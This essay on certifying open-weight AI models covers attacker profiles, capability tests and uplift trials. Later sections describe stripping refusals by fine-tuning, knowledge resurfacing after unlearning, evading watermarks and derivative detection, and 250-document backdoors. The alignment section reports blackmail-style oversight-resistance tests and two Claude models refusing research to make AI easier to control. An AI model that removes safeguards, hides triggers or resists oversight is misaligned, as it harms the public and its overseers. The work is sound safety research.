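A capability score means little until the certifier decides who might use the model, and for what. OpenAI, for example, rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). In cybersecurity, the company expects most catastrophic harm to come from advanced groups that use AI to run more operations at once. A model that explains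 the basics well might therefore be dangerous in biology but add little to the threat in cybersecurity.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated or inconsistent. Zhang proposes that they describe the attacker by six attributes before testing: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. One profile might be a biology graduate working alone with $5,000 and six months, and another a criminal group with ten programmers, $2 million and two years.

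Medical researchers do something similar when they publish their analysis plan before a trial, so that they can't choose a convenient one after seeing the data. A certifier that defined the imagined attacker in advance would be harder to pressure afterwards, because a developer whose model failed could not argue that the attacker was too clever.

A capable group can modify an open-weight model and share the result with people who could not have made it. Testers should therefore modify the model with the resources of such a group and then measure how much the modified version would help a beginner.

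Stronger attackers also make it harder for testers to rule out a danger. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

### With and without refusals

A test of the model as released is still worth running, because most users will never modify it. It says very little about the danger from those who do. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published in July 2025, show why with a simple formula:

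effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. These questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous questions that the model answers. To measure compliance, the researchers used an AI model to write 283 questions about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks.

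They tried this on Meta's Llama-3 family, which ranges from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (weights). Accuracy in biology rose with size, from about 55 per cent to about 85 per cent. But the released models typically complied with fewer than 5 per cent of the dangerous requests, so their combined scores stayed below 0.05, with one exception. A certifier who tested only the released versions would have rated the largest model about as safe as the smallest, although it was far more accurate in biology.

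In helpful-only variants, compliance rose to as much as 95 per cent, while accuracy hardly changed. If compliance rose from 5 to 95 per cent, the largest model's combined score would rise from about 0.04 to 0.81, and the smallest model's from about 0.03 to only 0.52. Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference between a model's two scores the safety gap, and found that it also widened with size in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family.

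The formula is a rough proxy. It assumes that a model would do as well on dangerous exam questions as on harmless ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues concede that this could overstate the danger. Choosing the right answer out of four is also much easier than guiding somebody through months of laboratory work. This matters especially for chemical weapons, because an attacker still has to obtain the ingredients and handle them without being poisoned.

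Testers can also damage the model while making the helpful-only variant and mistake the damage for safety. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals by fine-tuning, the quality of the model's answers to harmless questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. A second technique, which involved no training, left the quality almost unchanged. A certifier who used only fine-tuning would have tested a weaker model than an attacker could get.

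A newer study, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), guards against this by counting a result only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The study tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, with an automatic search that tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. Even with the limit on lost ability, every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. When the researchers dropped the limit, some models scored very high on this scale but had lost much of the competence that would make them useful to a criminal.

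TamperBench measures a model's willingness to answer harmful requests more than its skill at answering them, so a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous. A small model might answer every question about nerve agents and get most of them wrong. Certifiers can obtain helpful-only variants of current open models, so they have no good reason to leave them out of the tests.

### Training the model for the task

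A helpful-only variant shows the abilities that the developer gave the model, but an attacker might add more. The best public attempt to measure these added abilities is by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, who fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b before the company released it in August 2025.

The researchers assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first made a helpful-only version, which refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They then trained one version, with a web browser, to do as well as possible in biology, and another to do the same in hacking. They described their methods only in outline and did not release the modified weights.

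| Test | What it measures | Result for the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Above the expert baseline of about 20 per cent; the released model scored zero because it refused |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | One point above o3, a closed OpenAI model |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Below o3 and below the expert baseline of 54 per cent |
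| TroubleshootingBench | Solving problems in 52 procedures that are not available online | Below o3, but clearly above rival open models |
| Professional hacking contests | Breaking into deliberately flawed programs | Slightly better than before, within the margin of error; below o3 |
| Cyber ranges | Carrying out a whole attack on a simulated network | Zero without hints, as for every model tested |

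SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped to run four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese open model, with browsing. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available to the public but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

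In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither helped with hacking, because the original model never refused the hacking tests and browsing rarely turned up anything useful. The hacking version failed mostly through ordinary mistakes, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches, and practising on 264 easier hacking challenges did little to fix them.

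Fine-tuning for hacking can make a difference, and open models can be good at hacking. Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 for such work. By October 2026, the model had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000, according to *Open-weight models*, a page where the research group Epoch AI tracks such systems. Results from 2025 are a poor guide to the hacking ability of a model released in late 2026.

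OpenAI's researchers give several reasons why they might have underestimated what a modified gpt-oss could do. Their training data was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, their tools were simple, and they did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. But they did have OpenAI's own training methods, which a public certifier normally would not. If the certifier used weaker methods, it would establish a weaker lower bound on what the model could do. It might therefore do better to direct and watch the developer's engineers than to repeat the work alone.

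Casper and colleagues point out that, besides fine-tuning models, people can merge them, compress them or alter their internal activity while they run, and that researchers have studied these threats much less than fine-tuning. A certifier that tested only fine-tuning would have to disclose that it hadn't tested the other methods.

### Tools and repeated attempts

The same weights can perform very differently depending on the software around them. OpenAI calls this software the harness and says it affects how a model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. The company wants evaluation reports to state what claim the test setup was designed to support. Saying that a model failed a task with a basic terminal and one attempt is a much narrower claim than saying it can't do the task.

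Tools can also supply knowledge that the model lacks. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats could answer questions about them when given a suitable textbook or scientific paper. A certifier that tested such a model without documents or a browser would underestimate what it could do.

Allowing repeated attempts also raises scores. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional hacking challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker could easily make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws on a private computer, but probably not when trying to enter a bank's network unnoticed, because the failures would set off alarms. The same score might therefore be worrying for the first kind of attack and fairly reassuring for the second.

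Tools will also keep improving after the certifier finishes. A model that failed at a task with the tools available in January might succeed with better ones in June, even with the same weights. A certificate should at least state the tools used, the number of attempts and the date.

### What to compare the scores with

Testers can compare a model's score with those of human experts. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI had 12 scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience answer the questions, and used the 80th percentile of their scores as the baseline. But an expert-level score on written questions doesn't prove that a beginner could follow the model's advice in a laboratory.

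An uplift trial tests that more directly. Researchers give one group the model and another only ordinary resources, then compare how well they do on a harmless task that needs similar skills. Zhang lists uplift trials, automated tests, and attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour as the three main ways to evaluate misuse. Trials are slow because people have to do the work, so a certifier with 30 days would probably have to save them for models that did well on the automated tests.

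Comparisons with other models are fair only if testers treat every model alike. Wallace and colleagues compared their fine-tuned gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which they had not fine-tuned. This underestimated what the rivals could do, so it probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. A developer could get the opposite result by fine-tuning the rivals thoroughly and its own model only lightly. The choice of models to compare also greatly affects the verdict.

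### A worked example

Suppose a certifier has a confidential written exam on biological weapons, marked by specialists, and requires that no modified version of a model score 50 or more. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Version tested | Invented score | Below the limit of 50? |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 5 | Yes |
| Helpful-only | 38 | Yes |
| Fine-tuned in biology with $10,000 of computing | 46 | Yes |
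| Fine-tuned in biology with $1 million of computing | 54 | No |
| The $1 million version with a web browser | 58 | No |

The released model passes easily because it refuses nearly every question. The helpful-only variant also passes, but by a much smaller margin, and the model fails only after expensive fine-tuning. Whether it deserves a certificate therefore depends on which attackers the certifier considers. The model passes with a score of 46 if they are only people working alone with $10,000. It fails with 54 if they include a well-funded group, or with 58 if that group also gives the model a browser. Since such a group could share its version, a careful certifier would use 58.

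The testers' own budget matters in a different way, because underfunded testing makes models look safer than they are. If testers have only $10,000 to spend on computing, they will not see the 54, and the model will seem to pass whichever attacker they have in mind. Equipment can also limit testing. Dombrowski and colleagues' toolkit could not remove the safeguards from the largest Llama model on their eight powerful processors. They had to write separate software to do it, and could apply only one of their two techniques.

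The score of 46 is also uncertain. Wallace and colleagues warn that the margins of error on some of their tests were several points wide. If the margin here is five points, the true score could be 51, which is over the limit. The certifier should decide before testing whether a model passes when its measured score is below the limit, or only when the whole margin of error is.

A certificate also becomes less reliable over time. If the cost of computing halved every year, the $1 million run would cost $125,000 after three years, and people would still have the downloaded copies. Che and colleagues recommend following the engineering principle of testing a system under greater stress than anyone expects it to meet. A certifier could, for example, assume an attacker with five times the likely budget. The analogy is imperfect because nobody knows what fine-tuning methods will exist in three years,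 whereas engineers know roughly how much weight a floor will have to carry.

### Starting with cheap tests

Running the whole sequence on every open model would be wasteful. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) recommend starting with less demanding tests and moving to more demanding ones only when the first tests leave real doubt. Several of them work at the European AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity.

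Their example is an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. The cheapest test, HonestCyberEval, shows the model the code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only weak evidence that it could. If the model succeeds, a certifier would move on to BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work, and perhaps to CyberGym. CyberGym covers more flaws, and more kinds of flaws, but seems to be the most expensive test.

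Starting with a simple test could spare most small developers a long review, but for open models that test must use a helpful-only variant. Otherwise, the certifier may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability and stop too early. A model that tries to answer simple questions and does badly could reasonably skip the remaining tests. Mougan and colleagues also suggest treating open availability as an early sign of risk when there is no better evidence, which supports testing open models for longer if the first results are unclear.

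Each test would be judged by whether it is realistic, sensitive to differences in ability, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. OpenAI's cyber ranges were fairly realistic but not very sensitive. Every model scored zero without hints, so the ranges could show that all were far from carrying out a whole attack, but not which was closest.

### What developers test now

Few developers do much of this testing. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski and colleagues found that Meta had generally not published figures for the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models, that Alibaba had published only a brief safety evaluation of Qwen-2.5, and that DeepSeek had reported none for R1. As far as they could tell, neither Meta nor Alibaba had removed the safeguards before testing.

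The most systematic count comes from the research institute RAND. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (May 2026), Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues proposed evaluation approaches designed for open weights and checked existing practice against them. They reviewed 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all of the first four approaches (PE1 to PE4), and most met none. The review assessed how models were tested, so some of those that met none may be harmless. But a certifier starting today would have to produce most of the evidence itself.

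Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still described worst-case testing of open models as uncommon and said that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously under realistic threats.

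Thinking Machines has since published a fuller account of its testing than most developers. Before releasing Inkling and Inkling-Small, it ran three sets of internal tests. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking risks; a wide range of other misuse; and harmful prompts using text, images and audio in 17 languages. In each set, the models' results were in line with those of other open models.

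Four outside organisations also had early access to Inkling. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons-related fields, while Scale AI looked for general misuse. Handshake AI examined how the model treated vulnerable users, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. They did not find capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that from existing open models. Where they examined safeguards, they did not find them meaningfully weaker than those models' safeguards.

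Finally, the company fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its tests of dangerous capabilities. It reports that the modified versions gave no new help with the weapons-related or hacking tasks and remained comparable to existing open models.

This is good practice by industry standards, and the use of outside testers makes it more credible, but a certifier would need more. Thinking Machines describes training the models to comply but not, as OpenAI did, training them to be better at biology or hacking. It doesn't state the budget or the attacker it assumed, and it gives conclusions without scores. An outsider can't tell whether Inkling was well below the best open models or only just level with them, or whether another month of fine-tuning would have changed the conclusions.

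## Would the safeguards, and the certificate, outlast modification of the model?

A developer whose model does badly in a worst-case test can try to make the model harder to modify. If that worked, a certifier could approve a potentially dangerous model on the grounds that few people could afford the modifications needed to make it dangerous. The safeguard would have to stay with every copy of the weights and survive further training, and most safeguards in use fail at least one of these requirements. In the table, a step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model processes a batch of examples.

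| Safeguard | How it works | Does it travel with the weights? | What modification does to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| External filter | A separate program screens requests and answers | Only if the developer publishes it too | The user can switch it off |
| Trained refusals | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests | Yes | Dozens of steps of fine-tuning can remove them |
| Removal of knowledge after training | Further training disrupts what the model has learned about a subject | Yes | The knowledge usually returns after dozens or hundreds of steps |
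| Tamper-resistant training | The developer simulates attacks and trains the model to withstand them | Yes | Outside testers have usually needed several hundred steps at most |
| Filtering of training data | The developer removes dangerous material before the model can learn from it | Yes | One experiment withstood 10,000 steps, but the user can supply the missing information |

An external filter is still useful. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia publish filter models to go with their open models, and a hospital could run one to stop its own staff or patients from misusing its system.

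Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing open-weight models, covering training data, resistance to tampering, tests for tampering, staged release and the tracing of copies. Developers seldom report work on most of them. The researchers examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. The developers of six reported choosing training data with safety in mind, but none reported tamper-resistant training or any way of tracing copies. Some developers may have done this work without reporting it.

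### Why removed knowledge tends to come back

Further training seems to hide what a model has learned more than erase it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that describes the change as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. A little fine-tuning on a related task can then revive those abilities.

One of the stronger techniques, circuit breaking, trains the model so that text about a dangerous subject disrupts its internal processing. It works well against prompts designed to get around safeguards, but it quickly failed when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned such a model on ordinary encyclopaedia articles.

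Tamper-resistant training is meant to stop fine-tuning from removing a model's safeguards. The developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, and adjusts the weights to make the attack less effective. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) applied the idea to weapons knowledge and refusals, and described its method as the first to withstand the attacks it considered.

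*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) and a 2025 study of tampering by Che's team both tested such defences, including the 2024 method described above. According to O'Brien and colleagues, both found that the method struggled to resist fine-tuning and also damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. A defence that stops one attack can fail against another, or against the same attack with different settings.

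This has happened often enough that a certifier should be wary of any durability figure from a defence's inventors. Casper and colleagues note that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while the most resistance outside testers have found is around several hundred training steps. The two figures are closer than they look, because one step can use many examples. At 16 examples a step, 300 steps would use 4,800 examples.

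### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

O'Brien and colleagues, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and UK AISI, tried to stop the model from learning the dangerous material at all. They used information such as how viruses change and how laboratories modify them as a fairly harmless stand-in for the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon.

The team first had an AI model pick out key terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects. A simple program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, and the team removed them all. The flagged documents made up 8.42 per cent of those in the main phase of training, and many must have been about harmless biology.

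In the final phase, which used higher-quality and more specialised text, the team tried two filters. The stricter one again removed everything the program flagged. The milder one passed the flagged documents to a second AI model, which was trained to distinguish risky text from ordinary biology and put the harmless documents back. Filtering took little computing, since the second model used 0.83 per cent as much as the training itself.

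The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering, on 550 billion tokens each. They revised a standard exam because a model could score 46 per cent on it just by choosing the longest answer. On the harder version, which didn't let a model compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

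The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on up to 305 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary text didn't bring the knowledge back.

The attack was cheap, though. It took about 17 hours on two powerful processors, or roughly $100 at an assumed rent of $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for very little money. They think good training data may be the real obstacle, since the exam and documents used here cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. That is plausible, though one group could assemble the data and share it with others.

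The defence failed when the user supplied the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped, but no combination of defences worked when the model was fine-tuned and then given the same open-book test.

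How much this matters is hard to judge. A person could read a paper containing the answer without the model's help, and the model in the test was given the right passage rather than having to find it among thousands. Human experts search their own field better than beginners do, so a model ignorant of biology might also search the biology literature badly. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. Until somebody runs one, a certifier should assume that filtering hinders an attacker with few documents more than one with a good collection of them.

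Filtering training data also seems to work for detailed knowledge but not for general behaviour. Models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs many precise facts to help with a virus but hardly any to produce abuse. They also found that adding false biology documents to the training data did not improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subjects.

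Later work has refined the method. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead of whole documents, which keeps more of the useful material. Filtering worked better as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters. That is encouraging, but frontier models are more than a thousand times larger. *DETER* (2026) uses the documents that filtering would exclude. It repeatedly suppresses what the model learns from them during its original training, so that an attacker would need more fine-tuning to teach the model the subject later.

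### Filtering in released models

The results from models that people use are weaker. OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues found the filtering ineffective. The reason is unclear. The effects of filtering seem to last longer when it covers a whole scientific field than when it covers a niche topic, and small differences in method may matter. Developers rarely document how much data they removed or how much computing they used to remove it, so outsiders can't compare the two cases properly.

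"Filtered" can also mean very different things. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing pornography, personal data and duplicates, but defers filters aimed at individual harms until future training. A certifier would have to inspect the filter and samples of what it removed. Cryptographic methods could in principle let a developer prove that it had left out certain data, but Casper and colleagues consider them far too expensive for models of this size.

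In October 2026 Moonshot tried removing hacking material from the training of a near-frontier model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cybersecurity content, but not general programming, from two later phases of training. One phase uses specialised text after the main body of data, and the other uses practice tasks on which the model learns by trial and error. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model solved 81 per cent of the problems, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained with the cybersecurity content.

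The earlier Kimi K3 had scored 33 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The new model scored 48 points higher. It would have gained 57.5 points without the removal of hacking skills, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Hacking and programming skills overlap heavily, so a developer that wants to sell a model that programs well can't remove much of its hacking skill without harming its programming.

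Moonshot's aim was also modest. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company wants to avoid publishing weights that extend the overall frontier of hacking ability. It met that standard. On the ExploitBench hacking test, K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 per cent and OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. But K3.1 Pro outscored GLM-5.3, whose hacking skills had caused alarm in August and which scored 54.4 per cent.

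Moonshot's two scores don't show what would happen after tampering. The company built K3.1 Pro on the K3 base, so the new model presumably retains whatever K3 learned about hacking in the main phase of its training. Fine-tuning might recover the missing 9.5 points easily or hardly at all, and a certifier would have to find out which before crediting Moonshot with durable safeguards.

### What a certifier could honestly state

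Since enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, a certifier can only state which modifications its testers tried, how much effort they spent, and what the model could do afterwards. For one of the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, an honest statement might read roughly like this:

> Testers fine-tuned this version on 305 million tokens of specialist biology text, in four runs. Its score on the named exam stayed below the stated limit. The model answered well when testers gave it the relevant papers. They did not try merging it with other models.

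Casper and colleagues point out that researchers measure the effort needed to undo safeguards in steps, tokens, computing or human effort. Step counts sound impressive but mean little to the public. Money is a clearer measure, provided the certifier separates the cost of computing from the cost of data. In *Deep Ignorance*, these were perhaps $100 for computing and up to $200,000 for data.

A larger model raises the first figure. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, some 15 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The same amount of fine-tuning would therefore need about 15 times the computing, or $1,500 at the same assumed price. The true cost would be higher, because a model this big needs many processors at once and people who know how to run them, but a criminal group could still easily afford it.

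Certifiers could also measure how much effort it takes to reach the danger limit, which is more informative than whether a model passed at one fixed budget. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) takes this approach with AI models of proteins. The researchers train models of several sizes on data with different amounts of filtering, then measure how much computing it takes to recover the ability that filtering removed.

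If testers needed $50,000 to restore a dangerous ability, an attack is possible at that price, but a cleverer attacker might manage it for $5,000. The certifier should therefore report $50,000 as what its testers spent, not as the least an attacker would need.

Filtering also poses a timing problem, because a developer has to filter its data before training begins. Casper and colleagues warn that a poor filter may not become apparent until the end of a long training run. If a government reviewer discovers the flaw 30 days before release, the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch. A certifier that wants to rely on filtering would do better to examine the filtering plan before training starts.

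### One file or a whole family?

The simplest certificate would cover one exact file and include its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, so anyone could check whether a download matched the certified file.

Many users would never run the matching file, because people often compress large models by storing each weight less precisely. IT之家 reports that K3.1 Pro takes up about 5.6 terabytes at its original precision and about 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression. The smaller version has a different hash. Its makers intend it to behave the same way, but it may not, because compression can impair a model's safety. A certifier could test the few most popular compressed versions and list their hashes as well.

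Extending the certificate to later versions would be a mistake. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model differs from K3 mainly in the training done after the base model. That training was enough to raise the hacking score from 33 to 81 per cent, even with data removed. A certificate for K3 that automatically covered its successors would have approved a very different model.

Small changes by well-meaning users matter less, but they can still weaken safeguards, as the circuit-breaking experiment showed. Retesting every hospital's private copy would be impractical. Under a workable rule, any change to the weights would end the certificate, and anyone who wanted to publish a modified version as certified would have to repeat the tests the change could affect. Fine-tuning on clinical notes would require new tests of refusals and biology, but probably not of hacking. The hospital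 could keep using its own version as long as it didn't call it certified.

Even then, names could mislead people. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model's licence allows anyone to modify and redistribute it, but requires products with over 100 million monthly users or over $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K3.1-Pro". If the naming requirement applies to modified versions, customers could see a certified model's name on a product that runs an untested version.

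Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. This threshold sensibly spares hobbyists and small firms from rules meant for large developers, but it would be a very poor trigger for retesting.

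*Deep Ignorance* shows why a third of the original training compute is a poor threshold. The original training used 550 billion tokens, so the threshold would be about 183 billion. The attack used 305 million, about 600 times too few to count. Removing refusals takes far less. For safety, the trigger should depend on what the modification does to the model: whether it weakens refusals, adds knowledge of a dangerous field or raises scores on the original tests.

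### Finding the derivatives

Someone who strips the safeguards from a certified model and publishes the result under a new name won't apply for a retest. A certifier or hosting platform would have to recognise such copies before it could act on them.

A developer can build a watermark into the model, either as an unusual behaviour that the developer can test for or as a faint pattern in the weights. Watermarks that depend on the text-generation software are useless for open-weight models, because users can change that software. Watermarks built into the weights last longer, but Casper and colleagues report that current ones can become undetectable after compression, fine-tuning or merging, all of which are common modifications to open models.

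Researchers can also compare two sets of weights and test statistically whether their developers trained them independently. This needs no mark and takes little computing for a single pair. Mapping the ancestry of everything on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and developers may upload thousands of new models each day. A certifier has less to do, because it needs to compare new uploads only with the models it has certified. With 5,000 uploads a day and 20 certified models, that would be 100,000 comparisons a day, and a quick check of size and design would eliminate most of them.

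A determined person could evade these methods. They handle merged models badly, and most fail if someone trains a fresh model to imitate the original, because the new weights have no direct relation to the old. They also produce false matches, and a platform that removed a university's model because of one would need to offer a quick appeal.

Some developers might avoid the problem by never releasing a complete, freely usable model. They could keep some layers on their own servers, tie the model to approved hardware, or encrypt it so that it runs only on requests they have approved. Casper and colleagues treat these as possible steps towards an open release rather than as open releases. Keeping layers on a server makes the model slow, and attackers might reconstruct the missing layers. The encryption methods so far work only on models with tens of millions of parameters.

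### Hosting platforms as a checkpoint

Hosting platforms are the natural place to check certificates, since most people download weights from a few of them. A platform could compare each upload's hash with a public register and display the result. It could also label known derivatives as uncertified, and withhold any that appeared to come from a model with dangerous abilities until somebody had tested them.

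Hugging Face can already struggle to identify and remove models that break its own content rules, according to Casper and colleagues, and that is a simpler task. Tests that involve tampering cost much more than reading a model's description, so the platform would need either public money for testing or a rule that uploaders of very capable models provide their own test results.

The size of the best open models makes the checkpoint more effective. Ordinary home computers cannot run K3.1 Pro, so most users depend on a cloud company or a firm that sells access. Metro Libre reports that a firm earning more than $20 million a year must sign an agreement with Moonshot to sell the model as a service. Such an agreement could require the firm to run only certified versions and act on safety notices. None of this would affect a small model that fits on a laptop, or a group with its own data centre.

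### Withdrawing the certificate

If a certifier discovers, six months after release, that cheap fine-tuning gives an approved model a dangerous ability, withdrawing the certificate will not stop the downloaded copies from working. Tse and colleagues point out that each company that has built on an open model must choose to adopt any correction. If many products share the same base, they may all share the flaw.

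Withdrawing the certificate would still affect people who want to follow the rules, because platforms and cloud companies could drop the model and government departments could stop buying products based on it. Platforms could reach existing users by keeping the contact details of people who download a certified model and want safety notices.

Attackers can also learn from a public withdrawal which model to download. Software companies face a similar difficulty when they announce a flaw, but they can usually publish the repair at the same time. Nobody can repair the dangerous copies of an open-weight model against their owners' wishes. The certifier might therefore first warn the platforms and whoever could defend against the particular harm, then announce the withdrawal without the details of the fine-tuning.

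An expiry date would avoid some of this. If every certificate lapsed after a year unless the certifier renewed it, a lapse would not by itself reveal that anyone had found a problem. The expiry date would also force a retest with newer attack methods, although users who had stopped checking the register would not learn the result.

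## Can a government body certify that a model is aligned?

A hospital choosing an open model would want to know what the model can do and how well its safeguards resist tampering. It would also want to know how the unaltered model tends to behave, such as whether it admits its mistakes or obeys a stranger's instructions hidden in an email. Methods for testing these tendencies, called propensities, are much less mature than methods for testing capabilities.

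### Five tendencies a certifier could test

No test measures alignment as a whole. A certifier would have to choose particular kinds of bad behaviour and build situations where the model could engage in them.

| Tendency | How testers look for it | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Find out what answer the model gives normally, then give it a reason to say something else | It stayed honest under the pressures they tried |
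| Sabotage | Set it work that it might have a motive to spoil, and look for deliberate flaws | They caught no sabotage in those tasks |
| Resistance to oversight | Put it in a fictional company that plans to replace it, and give it a way to interfere, such as blackmail | It didn't interfere in stories that it may have recognised as stories |
| Obedience to planted instructions | Hide commands in an email or web page that it reads while doing a job | It ignored the attacks they knew about |
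| Hidden triggers | Repeat a task while changing one detail, such as the user's employer | None of the details they changed mattered |

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example of a sabotage test, in which four closed models worked as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. Some tasks gave the model a possible motive for sabotage, such as helping to make AI models less inclined to preserve themselves. A second AI model played the user and invented the output of the tools. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the research would change the tested model itself, and whether a user was present.

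They found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some runs, but every flagged run that people checked was a false alarm. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused the work, especially when it would reduce models' autonomy. A certifier would have to decide whether to count these refusals as failures. An open refusal is honest, and the company can give the job to somebody else. But a model that won't help make AI easier to control is mildly resisting oversight.

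Obedience to planted instructions, also called agent hijacking, is probably the easiest of the five to certify, because testers can see whether the model carried out an instruction, such as sending a stolen password, without guessing at its motives. But a pass goes out of date quickly. CAISI advises that hijacking tests keep adapting, because testers can find new weaknesses in systems that already resist the known attacks.

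Hidden triggers are the hardest to test for. The Manhattan Institute memo cites research by Anthropic and UK AISI in which as few as 250 poisoned training documents could plant a "backdoor" in a model. The memo acknowledges that there is no public evidence that a state has planted one in a Chinese model. However, testers have found that some Chinese models produced worse work when the prompt included certain topics or details about the user. In 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned topics such as Tibet, even if they were irrelevant to the task. In June 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government.

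Neither result proves intent, since a model could pick up such associations from its training data by accident. A certifier could catch this kind of trigger by running the same coding tasks for dozens of imaginary customers, but it could not find a secret phrase that way. A four-word phrase drawn from 10,000 common words would have 10^16 possibilities, and trying them all would take more than 300 years at a million tests a second.

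Even a model without a trigger can pass every test and still fail on rare occasions. If a model passes n independent tests, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A hundred clean runs are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. At that rate, a model that handles five million requests a day would still fail 500 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

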